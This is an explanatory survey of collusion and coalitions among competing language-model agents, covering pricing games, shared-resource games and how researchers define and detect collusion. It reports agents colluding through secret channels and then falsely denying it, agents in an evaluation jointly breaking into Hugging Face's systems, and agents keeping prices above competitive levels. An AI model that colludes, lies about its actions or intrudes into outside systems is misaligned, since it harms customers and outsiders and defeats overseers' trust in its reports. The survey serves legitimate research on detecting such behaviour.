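# Coalitions and collusion among language-model agents that compete for resources

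## What counts as competition, collusion and a coalition

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly receives observations and chooses actions towards an assigned goal. Researchers increasingly place several such agents in one setting, where they set prices against each other, bid in the same auctions or draw on the same limited resource. Some of these agents end up acting together in ways that harm a rival or a customer. Economists call this collusion when firms do it. Game theorists use "coalition" for a group of players who join forces and leave others out. Writing about AI agents now uses both words for at least four different things: agents that merely behave alike, agents that keep prices up by watching one another, alliances that agents negotiate in messages, and favouritism towards agents with the same group label. These have different causes, so a measure that stops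 one may not affect the others.

### How an experiment with competing agents runs

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) adapts *Cleanup*, an existing test environment, so that language models can play it in text. Four agents share a map with an orchard and a river. Pollution builds up in the river, and once it passes a threshold, no new apples grow. At each step an agent can move, collect an apple, clean the river, freeze a neighbouring agent for five steps, or do nothing.

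The experimenter's program sends each agent a prompt with the rules and its current observation, which in *Cleanup* is the whole map. The agent returns an action and a written rationale. The program then carries out all four agents' actions, credits the payoffs and writes the next prompt. One game lasts 30 steps. A language model retains nothing between calls, so the only history available to it is what the experimenter includes in the prompt. This choice affects how agents can respond to each other, because an agent cannot reward or punish a rival for what it did last round without that information.

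*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes competition from other interactions between agents by whether each agent has its own objective. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write software together have different roles but one goal, so none of them has anything to win from the others. Traders in a market may all aim to maximise profit, but each pursues its own profit. Agents that share a reward are also not competing with each other when they jointly disregard an instruction, as in the experiment by Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) that the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita described.

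Competition comes in degrees. In a zero-sum game, whatever one agent wins, the others lose. Two agents in such a game have nothing to gain by colluding, but if there are three, two can collude against the third. In a mixed-motive game, agents gain from cooperating but also compete over how to share the gain. In *Cleanup*, for example, everyone needs a clean river, but while one agent cleans, others pick the apples. Zeng and Rudzicz contrast *Cleanup* with *Liar's Bar*, a bluffing card game that they call purely competitive. *Liar's Bar* is not strictly zero-sum, because an agent that lets an honest claim pass earns two points that nobody else loses.

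### Nash equilibrium and the competitive benchmark

Saying that agents did better by acting together requires knowing how they would have done otherwise. Pricing research usually uses the Nash equilibrium as the reference point. This is a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), for instance, defines competitive prices as prices at or near that equilibrium.

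The table gives the profits of sellers A and B in two invented markets. In each market, both sellers choose once between a high and a low price. Customers readily switch to the cheaper seller in one market, while most stay with their current seller in the other.

| Price of A, price of B | Customers switch | Customers stay |
|---|---|---|
| High, high | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Low, high | 14, 2 | 9, 7 |
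| High, low | 2, 14 | 7, 9 |
| Low, low | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |

When customers switch, a seller makes more profit at the low price, whether the rival's price is high (14 rather than 10) or low (6 rather than 2). The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for both sellers to charge the low price, and the competitive benchmark is a profit of 6 each. When customers stay, a seller makes more at the high price, whether the rival's price is high (10 rather than 9) or low (7 rather than 6), so the benchmark is 10 each.

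Now suppose an observer finds two sellers who both charge the high price and both earn 10. In the market with loyal customers, competition would produce this result. In the other market, each seller earns 4 more than it would under competition and passes up an immediate gain of 4 from undercutting. The observer can't distinguish the two cases by prices and profits, which are identical. Matching prices don't show collusion either, since the sellers would also charge the same price under competition.

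### Collusion as gain for members and loss for outsiders

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) turned this kind of comparison into a general definition. The common notion of collusion has three parts: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a benefit to the members at the expense of others. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), the definition drops secrecy because the harm occurs with or without it, and drops intention to avoid assuming that artificial systems have intentions.

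What remains is a statement about payoffs. Write U_k(π) for the total payoff, with later rounds discounted, that agent k can expect when all the agents together behave according to the joint policy π. A joint policy π′ is *weakly collusive* relative to a baseline π if there are at least two colluders and at least one victim, no agent is both, and

- U_j(π′) > U_j(π) for every colluder j;
- U_i(π′) < U_i(π) for every victim i.

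It is *strongly collusive* if, in addition, both π and π′ are Nash equilibria. In the market where customers switch, a joint move from low to high prices satisfies the first condition, because each seller earns 10 instead of 6. It satisfies the second only if the model includes the customers, whom the higher prices harm, as players rather than as a demand curve. The move is not strongly collusive if the sellers meet only once, because either could earn 14 by cutting its price. If they meet repeatedly and care enough about later profits, high prices can become an equilibrium too.

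Zeng and Rudzicz applied the weak version to *Liar's Bar*, using a run without any secret tool as their baseline instead of a calculated equilibrium. They point out that language-model agents need not play Nash equilibria, and that checking the condition would take a separate analysis. When two of the four agents had a private message channel, their mean score rose from 10.33 to 31.80 points per game, while that of the other two fell from 3.89 to 3.06, so both inequalities hold. The future allies were already far ahead without the channel, so their lead over the others would have been poor evidence of collusion. The harm to outsiders is less certain than the gain to members, because it was only 0.83 points and the results come from three random seeds with small models.

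Rose and colleagues raise several objections to the definition. It presupposes utilities, and nobody has shown that language models have coherent ones. It sorts agents into fixed colluders and victims, although roles can change during a game. It also does not require agents to communicate, and Rose and colleagues think that agents who do not communicate are only coordinating. The objection about utilities matters little in a game where the experimenter awards points, because points can stand in for utilities, but it does matter outside such games. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation jointly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rose and colleagues note that no agent was worse off, since the victim was outside the game. They therefore let an outside party, such as the platform operator, decide which actions count as harmful.

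Whether cooperation counts as collusion can depend on whose standpoint we take. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, grants that the 2023 definition seems fair but notes that it also covers a trusted monitor that reports a misbehaving AI to a human auditor, who shuts it down. The monitor and auditor have gained at the AI's expense. One reply argues that collusion means secret agreement. As a counterexample, the discussion cites the Hugging Face break-in, which people called collusion even though a report found that the agents seldom reasoned about evading human detection. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives a usual definition that requires a coordinated deviation from prescribed rules or norms, which would exclude the monitor's report. The payoff test can establish who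 gained and who lost relative to a baseline, but it can't supply those rules, so someone must still argue that the outsiders were entitled to the baseline.

### Acting alike, colluding, and forming a coalition

The payoff test also fails to show how the agents came to act as they did. For example, the two sellers discussed earlier both charge the high price even though their customers readily switch.

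Two sellers may act alike because they run on the same model and reason alike from the same information. This is correlated behaviour, in which neither seller responds to the other's commitments and there is no agreement. It can still be profitable, as *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows for auctions. Suppose two bidders each bid an amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and the seller receives the higher bid. The seller receives 2/3 on average if the bids are independent, but only 1/2 if they are always identical, even though the distribution of each bidder's own bids is the same in both cases. In the paper's simulations, where all bidders' bids varied in ways that public information did not explain, strongly coupled bidders gained and the seller lost in every configuration they checked. The payoff test would count this as collusion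 if the seller were included among the players. To recognise it as correlated behaviour, one has to check what the bidders respond to. The pattern persists even when neither bidder can see the other's past bids.

Tacit collusion depends on sellers seeing each other's prices. Each seller keeps its price high because it sees the other do the same and expects retaliation if it cuts. Many economists make this threat part of the definition. Joseph Harrington, an economist quoted in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), uses "collusion" only for strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing. Others quoted in the same paper reply that high prices harm consumers whatever strategy produced them, and so the computational literature often calls any price above the competitive level "collusion". This broader usage is convenient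 for measuring harm, but it doesn't distinguish sellers that respond to each other from sellers that happen to err in the same direction.

In explicit collusion, the agents also have a channel through which they agree, usually messages. To test whether the messages keep the price high, the experimenter can block the channel and leave everything else in place, including the agents' view of past prices. If the price stays high, the messages were not sustaining it.

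A coalition leaves out agents who play the same game and could have belonged. Two sellers who fix prices in a market of two are not a coalition in this sense, because they harm customers but exclude no seller. In *Cleanup*, two players can form an alliance in which they divide access to the apples between themselves and freeze the other two players but never each other. The signs of a coalition are therefore that members treat each other differently from outsiders in the same position and share some of the gain (whether they stay depends on what they could get elsewhere). Favouritism towards agents with the same group label can produce a similar pattern. Researchers could distinguish the two by swapping the labels while leaving any agreement intact. Coalition members should keep favouring their partners, while label-based favouritism should shift to the agents who now share the label.

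### What outcomes, messages, reasons and interventions can establish

Prices, profits and scores show how much somebody lost relative to a benchmark, but not why. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) presents a model in which two sellers use pricing algorithms and have no channel for collusion, explicit or implicit, yet prices still end up above the competitive level. A test can also miss collusion. One that compares a single agent's bids with a competitive benchmark cannot detect the coupled bidders of Xu and colleagues, even with more data, because each bidder's own record is exactly what competition would produce. The pattern appears only when bidders are compared with each other.

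Messages can prove that agents proposed and accepted a deal, but not that they kept it. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of agents, found "collusion on paper", in which agents planned in writing to collude but then often chose actions that were not collusive. When agents collude tacitly, there are no messages proposing or accepting a deal.

The reasoning that an agent writes down before it acts gives some evidence of its motive. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) builds on earlier work that examined whether language-model sellers mention the risk of a price war and whether they respond to competitors' past prices. Checking both makes sense because an agent's account of itself can be false. Zeng and Rudzicz let four recent models accept a secret tool and later asked them whether they had accepted it. In 72 of 456 cases the agent denied it, almost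 always when the questioner could not check the record. Three of the four models made such denials. One of them, Claude Sonnet 5, also denied having accepted tools that were open to every player on equal terms, so a false denial is only weak evidence that an agent was hiding collusion.

Interventions come closest to showing a cause. In pricing research, the standard intervention is to force one seller to deviate and observe how its rival responds. Calvano and colleagues did this in 2020 with programs trained by Q-learning, a method in which a program learns the value of each action from experience. When they forced one program to undercut its rival for a single period, the rival lowered its price too, and then both prices recovered. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) credits this result with making the study a landmark for competition policy. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic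 Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), which argues that monopoly-level profits are not definitive proof of collusion, uses a similar test. After training its learning programs, it sets one of them to the Nash price at step 350,000.

However, a seller that cuts its price after a rival does may not be punishing the rival. In the market where customers switch, the seller earns 6 by following the cut and 2 by holding out, so it would follow out of self-interest alone. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) notes that most fully competitive markets show the same reaction. The review suggests also looking for sellers that pass up an obvious short-term gain. Calvano and colleagues also relied on whether high prices depended on the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a seller gives to the next period's payoff relative to the present one. The threat of a later price war should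 not deter a seller that ignores later profits.

The corresponding intervention for messages is to delete them. Rose and colleagues include this test in their definition of collusion, which requires that the agent stop taking the harmful action when a communication is removed. They count observing another agent's past actions as communication, so the test also covers tacit collusion. Their experiments measure only a correlation between communication and harmful action, because a monitor cannot always rerun events with one message missing. Researchers can usually do this in a laboratory game, so those who report only scores and transcripts from an experiment on competing agents miss the best evidence they could have collected.

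## Agents that behave alike without any agreement

Behaving alike benefits two sellers that happen to charge the same high price, but it hurts agents that share a resource of limited capacity, because they all try to use it at once and then all stay away. Several experiments on such resources give the agents no way to exchange messages, which makes them useful for studying correlated behaviour. Some of the researchers describe their results as the formation of tribes, but that word suggests far more than they measured.

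### The El Farol game

The standard model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who in 1994 described a bar in Santa Fe, El Farol, that people enjoy only when it is not too full. Each week they decide independently whether to go, knowing only past attendance. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) explains that in Arthur's model, low attendance leads more people to predict a quiet evening, so more of them go and attendance rises again. A prediction that everyone shares turns out to be wrong, because people who all expect an empty bar will all go and fill it.

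For AI agents, researchers replace the bar with computing power, energy or bandwidth. N agents share C units per round, and each agent either requests one unit or holds back, without knowing what the others are about to do. If at most C agents request, each of them gets a unit. If more than C do, the system overloads. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, scored each agent as follows:

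| | At most C requests | More than C requests |
|---|---|---|
| Agent requests | +1 | −1 |
| Agent holds back | −1 | +1 |

Take three agents and one unit, and let each agent request with probability 1/3. The agents may decide independently, or they may be perfectly synchronised, so that all three always do the same thing. The number of requests then has these probabilities:

| Requests in a round | Independent agents | Synchronised agents |
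|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8/27 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 12/27 | 0 |
| 2 | 6/27 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/27 | 1/3 |

Average demand is one unit in both columns. Independent agents overload the system in 7/27 of rounds (25.9%), and synchronised agents in 1/3. The variance of demand, a measure of how widely it spreads around its average, is 2/3 for independent agents and 2 for synchronised ones. Independent agents use the unit in 44% of rounds, but synchronised agents never use it, because either none of them requests it or all three do.

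More generally, if each agent requests with probability p and any two agents' decisions have correlation ρ, the variance of demand is Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]. Mori and Johnson conclude that correlation directly raises the risk of overload, which is true in the example above but not in every case. If ten agents share one unit and each requests it with probability 1/10, independent agents overload the system in 26% of rounds and synchronised agents in only 10%, although all ten then request at once.

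Mori and Johnson use independent requests with probability C/N as their baseline, because average demand then equals capacity. This baseline is a standard for safety and differs from the competitive benchmark, the Nash equilibrium in which all agents request with the same probability. Under their payoff rule, an agent that holds back loses a point whenever there is no overload, even if its own request would have caused one. It would also have lost a point by requesting, so it gains nothing by preventing the overload. With three agents and one unit, the equilibrium request probability is 1/2 rather than the baseline's 1/3, and the system overloads in half of all rounds. With four agents and two units, an agent wins by requesting if at most one other agent requests, and by holding back if all three others request. These events are equally likely at a request probability of about 0.65, which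 produces overloads in about 57% of rounds, compared with 31.25% under the random baseline.

### Tribes made of agents that never met

Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds, each with three or four agents, for a total of 154 agents. The agents could not communicate and did not know that the other players were language models. Each one saw only its own results and the total demand of the last five to ten rounds. In games with four agents and two units, large models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and small models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. Both rates are far above the random baseline. Self-interested agents would overload the system in 57% of rounds at equilibrium, which is close to the small models' rate, so only the large models requested more than was in their own interest.

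It is unclear whether model size caused the difference, because the runs also varied the number of agents, the capacity, the personality prompts and the method of adding randomness. Mori and Johnson warn that the large-model and small-model runs may have differed in personalities or randomness, and they give single percentages without confidence intervals.

Mori and Johnson suggest that the models reason alike about the same short history and therefore request at the same moments. Their measurements give this little support. They calculated a diversity score that equals the number of agents when no two agents' requests are correlated, and 1 when all are perfectly correlated. Groups of three agents with the same personality scored between 2.88 and 2.98. Agents that flipped coins, and so were independent by design, scored 2.80. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the score can be high even when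 agents behave almost identically, because agents that request in nearly every round leave little variation to correlate.

High average demand is enough to explain the overloads. Three agents described as optimistic in their prompt overloaded the system in 89% of rounds, and three independent agents that each request 80% of the time would do so in 89.6%. The optimists' prompt also included an expectation that the bar would not be too crowded, which comes close to an instruction to go. Three risk-averse agents, whose prompt included a preference for staying home when in doubt, overloaded the system in 25% of rounds. These agents requested at similar rates, but there is no sign that they coordinated when to request.

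Mori and Johnson derived the tribes in a later step of their analysis. They described each agent by five measures, such as how often it requested a unit and how long it went without one. They then grouped the agents with k-means, an algorithm that divides data points into a preset number of clusters of similar points. They set the number to three and named the resulting clusters.

| Cluster | Agents | Share of rounds with a request | Share of rounds with a request during an overload | Longest spell without a unit (mean) |
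|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 74 | 84.5% | 73.7% | 35.0 rounds |
| Aggressive | 42 | 58.6% | 20.6% | 10.6 rounds |
| Conservative | 38 | 20.0% | 18.3% | 73.5 rounds |

Since the algorithm pooled agents from all runs, two agents can belong to the same "tribe" without ever having played each other. None of the five measures records how an agent treated another agent. The clusters also follow the assigned personalities. The Conservative cluster contained 58% of risk-averse agents, and about three quarters of optimists and trend-followers were in the Opportunistic one. Run length may explain some of the remaining pattern, because an agent in a 30-round game cannot go 73 rounds without a unit. Mori and Johnson also say that their exact prompt wording may have produced part of the pattern.

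The cluster figures do not fit the headline result either. Mori and Johnson report that 19 of 20 agents in the four-player games with large models fell into the Aggressive cluster, whose members made a request during an overload in 20.6% of rounds on average. With two units, an overload takes at least three requests, so if 72.5% of rounds were overloads, the four agents in a game made at least 3 × 0.725 = 2.175 such requests per round, an average of 0.54 each. The rates of all 20 agents would then add up to at least 10.9. The one agent outside the cluster can account for at most 1, leaving at least 9.9 for the other 19. But the rates of all 42 agents in the cluster add up to only 42 × 0.206 = 8.7. Either the 72.5% comes from different runs, or one of the figures is wrong.

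### Groups that the experimenter programmed

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, varied scarcity more systematically. Seven agents competed for between one and six units over 500 rounds. They ran on six small, old models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters, and each model had a narrow job. A program gave it the recent demand figures as a string of digits and read off the probabilities it assigned to the next digit. Code outside the model added up the probabilities of all numbers up to C, which yielded a forecast q that there would be room. The agent then requested with probability

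d·q + (1 − d)(1 − q),

where d, its "disposition", lies between 0 and 1. At d = 1 the agent follows the forecast. At d = 0 it does the opposite and requests when the model expects an overload. The language model supplied a forecast, and a formula with a random draw made the decision.

Johnson compared five populations. The simplest consisted of independent coin-flippers that requested the resource with probability C/N. The most elaborate combined different models, dispositions that changed with success, and a rule for forming groups. The coin-flippers overloaded the system least when C/N was below about 0.5, but above that ratio the elaborate populations brought overloads close to zero. Adding groups to the learning population cut overloads by 11.9 percentage points at C = 2 but made them slightly more frequent when capacity was plentiful.

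Johnson explains the benefit of groups by their effect on the variance of demand. The seven agents usually settled into two groups of three and one loner. If the members of each group act as one and the groups are independent of each other, each group's contribution to the variance grows with the square of its size. The total is then 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 7² = 49 for a single herd of seven. Dividing a herd into groups therefore helps, but seven independent agents would do better still, with a variance of only 7 in the same units. The argument also suggests why the crossover lies near one half. When one group of three requests and the other holds back, demand is three or four units, depending on the loner, which exceeds a capacity of two but not a capacity of four.

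However, Johnson wrote the grouping rule into the code. Agents gained loyalty to a group through shared success, and an agent whose loyalty fell below a threshold moved to the group with the most similar disposition. Johnson calls this "an external sensing layer" and leaves open whether devices would develop such groups on their own. The experiment therefore shows how groups of a given size affect congestion, but cannot show that language models form such groups.

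Johnson also reports that some agents gain points even when the system overloads. With one unit of the resource available, agents that followed their forecasts won in 84.2% of rounds, although the system overloaded in 91.5%. Under the payoff rule, an agent can win during an overload only by holding back, so at least 75.7 of those 84.2 percentage points came from holding back. In those rounds, the agents correctly predicted a crowd and won without getting any of the resource.

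### What agents do when they can watch each other

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, tested more directly whether a common history makes agents move together. They had ten copies of one model, Qwen2.5 7B, play six games for 20 rounds each, among them a version of El Farol. By default, an agent knew its own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result. The experimenters then added between 10 and 90 links, each of which let one agent see another's past actions. The agents could not send messages. (Agents that can talk do form social groups in an El Farol setting, as *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) describes.)

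In all six games, what an agent had seen others do helped predict how it changed its own behaviour, beyond the general trend. Agents imitated what they saw in five games and avoided it in El Farol. Avoidance is sensible for one agent, but when many agents avoid the same crowded resource, they leave it idle and may then return together. Adding links between agents tended to raise the group's total payoff, or leave it unchanged, in the games that reward acting alike. It tended to lower the payoff in El Farol and in a game where agents could free-ride on others' contributions. Because the experimenters controlled who saw whom, these results are better evidence for correlated behaviour than a high rate of overloads. However, they come from a single small model, and Ilami and Heydari do not claim that the pattern holds for others.

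### Draining a reserve that grows back

In El Farol, an overload in one round does not affect capacity in the next, but what users take from fisheries, groundwater or batteries today reduces what they can take later. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, groups of language-model agents shared a renewable resource of this kind, and most groups failed to preserve it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) examines at what point the failure begins and whether the agents could have avoided it.

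Four copies of the same model played electricity users who had surplus solar power by day and unmet demand at night. An agent could store energy in its own battery, contribute some to a shared reserve, reduce its consumption or draw on the reserve. Each agent was prompted to maintain its own electricity supply and warned that heavy use could shrink the reserve's capacity for everyone. The agents could see the level of the reserve but not each other's withdrawals, and they could not communicate.

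The reserve held up to 60 kilowatt-hours and started half full, the level at which it grew back fastest. After using their own surplus, the four agents together still needed 11 kilowatt-hours per round. The reserve could regain up to 13.75 kilowatt-hours per round in the abundance condition, but only 9.17 in the harshest scarcity condition. Only the rate of regrowth changed between these conditions, so any difference in behaviour must come from scarcity and its consequences.

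All three models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3) kept the reserve at or above the level of fastest regrowth when resources were abundant and, with small exceptions for Gemini, when demand exactly matched peak regrowth. Under the harshest scarcity, 29 of 30 runs practically emptied the reserve within 24 rounds. This hurt the agents themselves, who had to take energy from the grid as a last resort, more than 93% of it in the second half of the game. Asking the models to reason for longer helped Gemini considerably but made no significant difference to GPT or Grok.

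Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared these results with two calculated benchmarks. In one, a planner chooses a common policy for the whole group. In the other, each agent maximises only its own electricity service. The reserve survives in both when the discount factor is 0.95, but at 0.90 self-interested agents drain it about as badly as the language models did. Self-interest alone therefore doesn't explain the depletion, because patient self-interested agents would have preserved the reserve. The models' choices looked impatient, but the researchers note that limited planning or a poor grasp of regrowth could produce the same pattern. The benchmarks are also approximate and assume that the game never ends, whereas the agents played for 24 rounds without knowing when it would stop.

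Collusion would have improved the agents' results, but they did worse than the benchmark for patient competitors. No agent gained at another's expense, and there were no groups among them. So the experiment shows that scarcity can lead agents to over-use a resource, but it does not test the theory that competition over resources turns human groups against each other.

### Agreement when nothing is scarce

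Agents can also converge when they have nothing to compete for. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions, such as "k" or "z". One agent at a time saw a list of the others' current opinions and had to choose which to support. The agents had no memory, earned no reward and were not told to agree. In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did.

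For nearly all the models, a single formula described how they chose. Let m be the difference between the two camps divided by the size of the group. An agent then adopts the first opinion with a probability of about

½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where β is the "majority force". If 30 of 50 agents support the first opinion, m is 0.2. At β = 1, an agent adopts it with a probability of 60%, which merely reproduces its present share. At β = 3.75 the probability is 82%, so the majority grows with each choice. Full agreement within a reasonable time requires β to exceed about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, or roughly 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

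In most models β fell as groups grew, which limits the size of group that can agree. De Marzo and colleagues put the limit at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000. They link the limit to a model's general ability and report no major differences between models in simple counting tasks. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) disputes this and attributes the limit to how agents turn a long list into a count, because they recognise a strong majority in a list of any length but miss a weak one. If so, agents given a tally instead of a list should be able to agree in much larger groups. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, quotes De Marzo as saying that the results do not show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

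In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied agents that do have a reason to match. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Each gains 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. To simulate large populations, the researchers first recorded how likely a model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then sampled from those probabilities instead of calling the model each time.

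Almost all populations settled on one word, and the winner was more predictable in larger populations. For one pair of words, the same word won in 60% of runs with three simulated GPT-4o agents, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. For another pair, single Llama agents without any memories leaned towards one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. Tests of a single agent can therefore miss what a population of its copies will do, even when the copies have made no agreement.

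### What a coalition would look like in the same game

A coalition is possible in the El Farol game, but it would look different from a synchronised crowd. Suppose three agents again compete for one unit. Agents A and B always do the opposite of each other and swap roles every round, while agent D flips a coin. If D requests, the system overloads and the partner that held back scores +1. If D holds back, the partner that requested scores +1. In either case, the other partner and D each score −1. A and B therefore average 0 points per round, and D averages −1. If all three flipped coins, each would average −0.5. No agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour, so the arrangement meets even the strong version of the 2023 definition of collusion.

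The requests of A and B would have a correlation of −1, and Mori and Johnson's diversity score would drop to about 1.8. The scores they report for three agents with the same personality are all close to 3, which makes such a pair unlikely. Their agents would also have had trouble finding a partner, because they saw how many agents had made requests but not which ones. They could have reached the arrangement only by trial and error, because A could not send B a message proposing it.

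## How collusion arises without communication

Tacit collusion is easier for sellers than for the two partners in the El Farol example, because each seller can usually see what the other charges.

### How retaliation and patience hold prices up

Suppose two sellers charge the same high price every period. Either could earn more in the current period by undercutting the other. But the other seller sees the cut and can lower its own price in the next period, and from then on both earn less than before. A seller that expects this response keeps its price high if the later losses outweigh the one period of extra profit. Its rival does the same, although neither has proposed it.

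The simplest strategy of this kind is the grim trigger. A seller charges the high price until somebody undercuts it, and the competitive price forever afterwards. The idea goes back to a 1971 paper by James Friedman, which Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, apply to trading agents. Let π_C be a seller's profit per period at the collusive price, π_D its profit in the period when it deviates by cutting its price, π_N its profit at the competitive price, and δ the discount factor. A seller that keeps to the high price can expect

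π_C + δπ_C + δ²π_C + … = π_C / (1 − δ).

A seller that cuts its price gets the higher profit once and the competitive profit from then on:

π_D + δπ_N + δ²π_N + … = π_D + δπ_N / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that keeping the high price is at least as good when π_C ≥ (1 − δ)π_D + δπ_N, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (π_D − π_C) / (π_D − π_N).

The numerator is what the seller gains in the period of the cut. The denominator is that gain plus the amount it loses in each later period.

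Suppose customers buy Q = 12 − 2p + r units from a seller that charges p while its rival charges r, and each unit costs 2 to make. The seller's profit is (p − 2)(12 − 2p + r), which is largest at p = 4 + r/4. If both sellers choose their prices this way, both charge 5.33. Their joint profit is largest when both charge 7.

| | Own price | Rival's price | Own profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
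| Competition | 5.33 | 5.33 | 22.22 | 22.22 |
| Collusion | 7 | 7 | 25 | 25 |
| Cut to the competitive price | 5.33 | 7 | 27.78 | 16.67 |
| Most profitable cut | 5.75 | 7 | 28.13 | 18.75 |

If the seller cuts to 5.33, it gains 2.78 in that period and loses 2.78 in every later one, so the threshold discount factor is 2.78/5.56 = 0.50. A cut to 5.75 gains more, 3.13, and raises the threshold to 3.13/5.90 = 0.53. Because this is the most profitable cut, the seller will keep the high price only if its discount factor is at least 0.53. At a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the high price is worth 250 and the best cut is worth 228. At 0.3, the cut is worth slightly more (37.6 against 35.7).

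The threshold also depends on how quickly the rival retaliates and for how long. If the rival takes two periods to react instead of one, the threshold rises to 0.73. If it reacts at once but returns to 7 after a single period of competitive pricing, no seller is patient enough, because the punishment costs 2.78, less than the 3.13 gained from the cut. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter sellers with a discount factor of at least 0.67. The threat fails if the sellers know which period is the last. Both will cut their prices in that period, so neither has anything to lose by cutting in the period before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

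Collusion need not occur even when the condition holds. Two very patient sellers can stay at 5.33 forever, since neither gains by raising its price alone. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory of repeated games identifies the outcomes sellers could sustain but does not predict which one they will reach. Researchers also do not know how much weight a language model gives to later profits, since its prompt usually just tells it to maximise long-run profit. Experiments are therefore needed to find out what such agents do.

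### Two language models set prices

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024, most recently extended in August 2026) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. In each period, an agent's prompt contains its unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and a record of the last 100 periods with both firms' prices and its own sales and profits. The prompt omits the demand formula and the fact that a language model sets the other firm's prices. Each agent also writes down its plans and insights, which appear in its next prompt. The agents can communicate only through their prices.

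Fish and colleagues compared two prompts. Both make long-run profit the top priority and encourage the agent to explore different pricing strategies. The first, here called the profit prompt, adds that the agent should not do anything that undermines profitability. The second, here called the undercutting prompt, allows risky or aggressive exploration and reminds the agent that pricing below the competitor typically leads to more sales. Neither prompt mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars.

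In 21 runs with each prompt, prices and profits ended up above the competitive level. With the profit prompt, GPT-4's profits came close to those of a monopolist that owned both firms, and its prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. The undercutting prompt led to lower prices, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods for these runs and for two later experiments.

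| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | 1.69 | 28.62 |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt that prefers earlier profit | 1.69 | 28.25 |
| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 1.92 | 33.75 |

The reminder about undercutting told the agents nothing new, but it seems to have changed what they focused on. Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether a price below the competitor's would typically sell more, and agents with either prompt said yes in 20 out of 20 cases. When the two firms used different prompts, both charged more than the competitive price, but the firm with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more than its rival.

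GPT-5.2, which Fish and colleagues tested in February 2026, also charged more than the competitive price, so better reasoning had not removed the tendency towards high prices. Its average price was 71% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly benchmark, but its average profit was only 43% of the way. This can happen if some pairs of firms charge more than the monopoly price or if the two firms in a pair charge different prices.

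The researchers also tested GPT-4 in auctions, in which the higher of two bidders wins an item and pays its own bid. Both bidders value the item at v. If they competed fully, each would bid v and earn nothing, so any profit they make comes at the seller's expense. Each bidder earned 0.115v on average when the prompt said that lower bids lead to lower payments, but only 0.006v when it said that higher bids win more often. Two perfectly colluding bidders could bid almost nothing and earn 0.5v each, so even with the first prompt the agents made less than a quarter of the possible gain.

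### Evidence that the agents fear a price war

If the repeated-game explanation is right, the agents keep prices high because they expect a price cut to provoke retaliation. Fish and colleagues looked for this expectation in what the agents wrote. The plans from the main experiment contain 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mention a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one.

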